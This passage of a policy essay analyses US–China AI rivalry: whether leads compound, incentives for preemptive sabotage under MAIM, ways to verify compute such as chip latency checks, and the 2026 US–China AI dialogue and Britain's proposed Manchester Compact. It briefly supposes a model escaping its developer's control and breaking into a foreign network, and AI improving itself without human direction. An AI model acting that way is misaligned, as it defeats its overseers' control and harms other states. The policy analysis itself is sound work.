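Better AI, however, may speed up the development of still better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way. A constant gap in months can therefore hide a growing gap in capability. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another and the abilities of both countries' AI double every year. The leader is then half a doubling ahead, so its AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If AI research speeds up until abilities double every two months, a laggard still following the same path six months later is three doublings behind,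 and the leader's AI is eight times as capable.

Critics doubt that the gap would stay at six months. Peter Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that the American and Chinese programmes were probably only months apart. Delaney thinks China might rely on catching up quickly, either because progress is fairly slow or because it can steal the weights of new models. In the example, if the gap shrinks from six months to one while the doubling time falls from twelve months to two, the leader is still only 1.4 times ahead. The disagreement is therefore about whether followers would speed up as much as the leader.

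Copying a rival's model would not be enough alone to match its AI power. A country that stole the model on the day its rival finished it, but had a tenth of the computing capacity, could run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed. Delaney mentions China's shortage of computing capacity as a reason to doubt that it could keep up even with the same models.

Mazarr questions whether a lead in AI would quickly become a lead in power. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a long series of small steps, and thinks that many gains would take years to have an effect because people still have to test discoveries and manufacture goods. Delaney adds that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, since a country can isolate its command systems and dozens of warheads might survive. A country far behind in AI research might therefore still be able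 to retaliate, and so remain safe in many ways.

This is a strong argument against assuming that the winner of a race would dominate the world. But it does not guarantee the weaker country's safety, which depends on how well its nuclear force would withstand weapons that nobody has invented. Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. He found no sign that either government yet expected a sudden shift. He reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

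Rapid change in AI makes it harder for rivals to recognise a balance, even if leads do not compound. The United States and the Soviet Union could leave the launcher limits of 1972 in place for five years because missiles and submarines took years to build. A description of the AI balance might be out of date before diplomats could use it.

### The temptation to attack early

A government that fears a rival will gain an irreversible lead could attack before it is sure. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the rival's project will bring dominance within months. The fighting that followed an attack would do it 40 units of harm, and the rival's success would do it 100. If the government could learn the truth by waiting a month, it would avoid a needless attack half of the time. But if the bid were real, there is a chance d that it would be too late to stop it by then.

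The expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × [100d + 40(1 − d)], or 20 + 30d. If d is 10%, the loss is 23 and the government should wait, but if d is 90%, it is 47 and the government should attack at once, even though the evidence is no stronger. Attacking becomes the better choice when d rises above 2/3. So MAIM would be far more dangerous if Abecassis is right about the speed of recursion than if Hendrycks and Khoja are right.

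The rival can make the same calculation and decide to attack first. Arnold describes a spiral like that of Schelling's burglar, and RAND's analysts warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that the threat was credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They added that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

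Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the charge that MAIM would cause such attacks by arguing that an unregulated race is likely to cause them. They also argue that if both sides know the steps of escalation, they should have time to negotiate before either does something drastic. Delaney also expects China to begin with small acts of sabotage. However, under the calculation above, a government has less reason to begin gently when it thinks time is running out.

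Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would disperse, hide and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. This would bring AI closer to the nuclear model, but hidden data centres are harder to count, so each side would know less about the other's progress. Mazarr wants better intelligence to make up for this, and continued investment so that America does not fall decisively behind.

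Whether a country should protect its own data centres or threaten to attack its rival depends mainly on whether a lead in AI compounds. If it does, protecting data centres will not keep the country safe from a rival that is pulling ahead, and it may want the ability to stop that rival. If AI spreads quickly, the country can wait, and threatening to attack only adds danger. Neither government can be confident which is true, so both have a reason to want better information before choosing.

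### What could make a balance visible

Governments could start by declaring their computing capacity, listing their large data centres and the number of advanced chips in them, much as the superpowers listed their missiles. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could check these lists against production and sales records.

Suppose a country has acquired two million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them, which leaves 100,000 missing. If a forbidden training run needs 20 million chip-days of computation, the missing chips could complete it in 200 days. If better algorithms halve that requirement within a year, the same chips would need only 100 days. Inspectors would then have half as long to find the hidden site, even though the cheater has added no chips. A ceiling on chips would therefore need frequent revision, unlike one on warheads, whose destructive power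 doesn't double with better software.

Chips could also help to verify the declarations. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checking where chips are, and one way to do this is to send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 150 km away, provided that nobody has copied its secret key to another machine. This would show where the chip was but not what it was computing. Other features might record how long it ran or how many chips worked together. A government would have to trust that a foreign-designed chip did not also contain a hidden off switch, and the location check would miss any chips that were not built to support it.

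Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more, for example by comparing its records with the power it had used. But they might also learn how a laboratory trained its model, or find a way to steal it. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe here, because an inspector with enough access might copy the model, the most valuable thing in the data centre, whereas a weapons inspector could not leave with a missile.

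Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to do part of the inspection. In principle, both governments could examine the program beforehand, and it could then report only whether the laboratory had broken an agreed rule. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and may not be ready when governments need them.

Incident reports would be the easiest measure to start with, because each government decides what to reveal. They could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, for example if a model escaped its developer's control and broke into a foreign network. But they are poor evidence about the balance, since a country that reports nothing may have safe models, weak models or incidents it has concealed.

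| Method | What it could show | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Declared capacity | The size of the known programme | Where the data centres are and how large |
| Chip-based checks | That declared chips are where their owner says | Locations, and perhaps patterns of use |
| Inspections | Whether a declared site follows the rules | Training methods, security gaps, possibly the model itself |
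| Incident reports | That a particular event was an accident | Weaknesses in a country's models and safeguards |

None of these would directly measure how capable a secret model is. Declared capacity combined with checks on the chips would probably be most useful, since it would limit what a rival could train in secret and neither side would have to expose its models. Under MAIM, however, a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets, so a government would be more willing to declare them if it did not expect an attack.

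### The American–Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have begun by planning to warn each other of serious AI incidents. On 24 September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reports. At the White House that day, Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced the warning channel and regular talks.

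In the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz reported that the White House also claimed both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text did not use it. The texts also differed slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which was "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

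Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same technology. But AI researchers normally reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. An official who took the American name literally might think the channel didn't cover an incident with an ordinary model, and so not report it. A Chinese counterpart might then suspect concealment. A written definition could prevent this, but neither quoted text contains one.

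In October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, argued that the United States and China first had to agree on what counted as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what would happen if one side failed to report. A treaty's counting rules and commission would settle similar questions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November officials had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

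On 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could be valuable because, if both countries ran the same tests, they would at least have some results in common, although each might keep its best model out of them.

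Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not go into a specific definition. It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place, at Shenzhen or separately. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's commentary (2026) for the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month.

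The incident channel could give each side somewhere to ask about a puzzling event, which was part of the Standing Consultative Commission's work under SALT I. But the two governments have announced no unit of measurement, ceiling or exchange of figures, so they have not yet described a balance that either could recognise. They did not describe one in their May formula on "strategic stability" either.

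Washington may not want to recognise a balance. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that this competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, and he may be right, because rivals can share a safety rule while they compete. They could also recognise an unequal balance, as the naval powers did in 1922. But that would require Beijing to accept a lasting American lead or Washington to accept a limit on it, and neither has offered to.

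### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, the development Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter.

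If governments let outsiders examine more than released products, independent checks could bring the compact closer to verification than the American–Chinese channel has come. A public text would also let each signatory see what the others had accepted. But the compact is so far a proposal for principles. A government could follow all of them while building AI as fast as it liked, and its rivals would still have no figure for its strength.

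The compact could still settle questions that the September announcements did not, such as what to call the technology and which incidents the two governments must disclose. Officials from Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate these terms in a single text.
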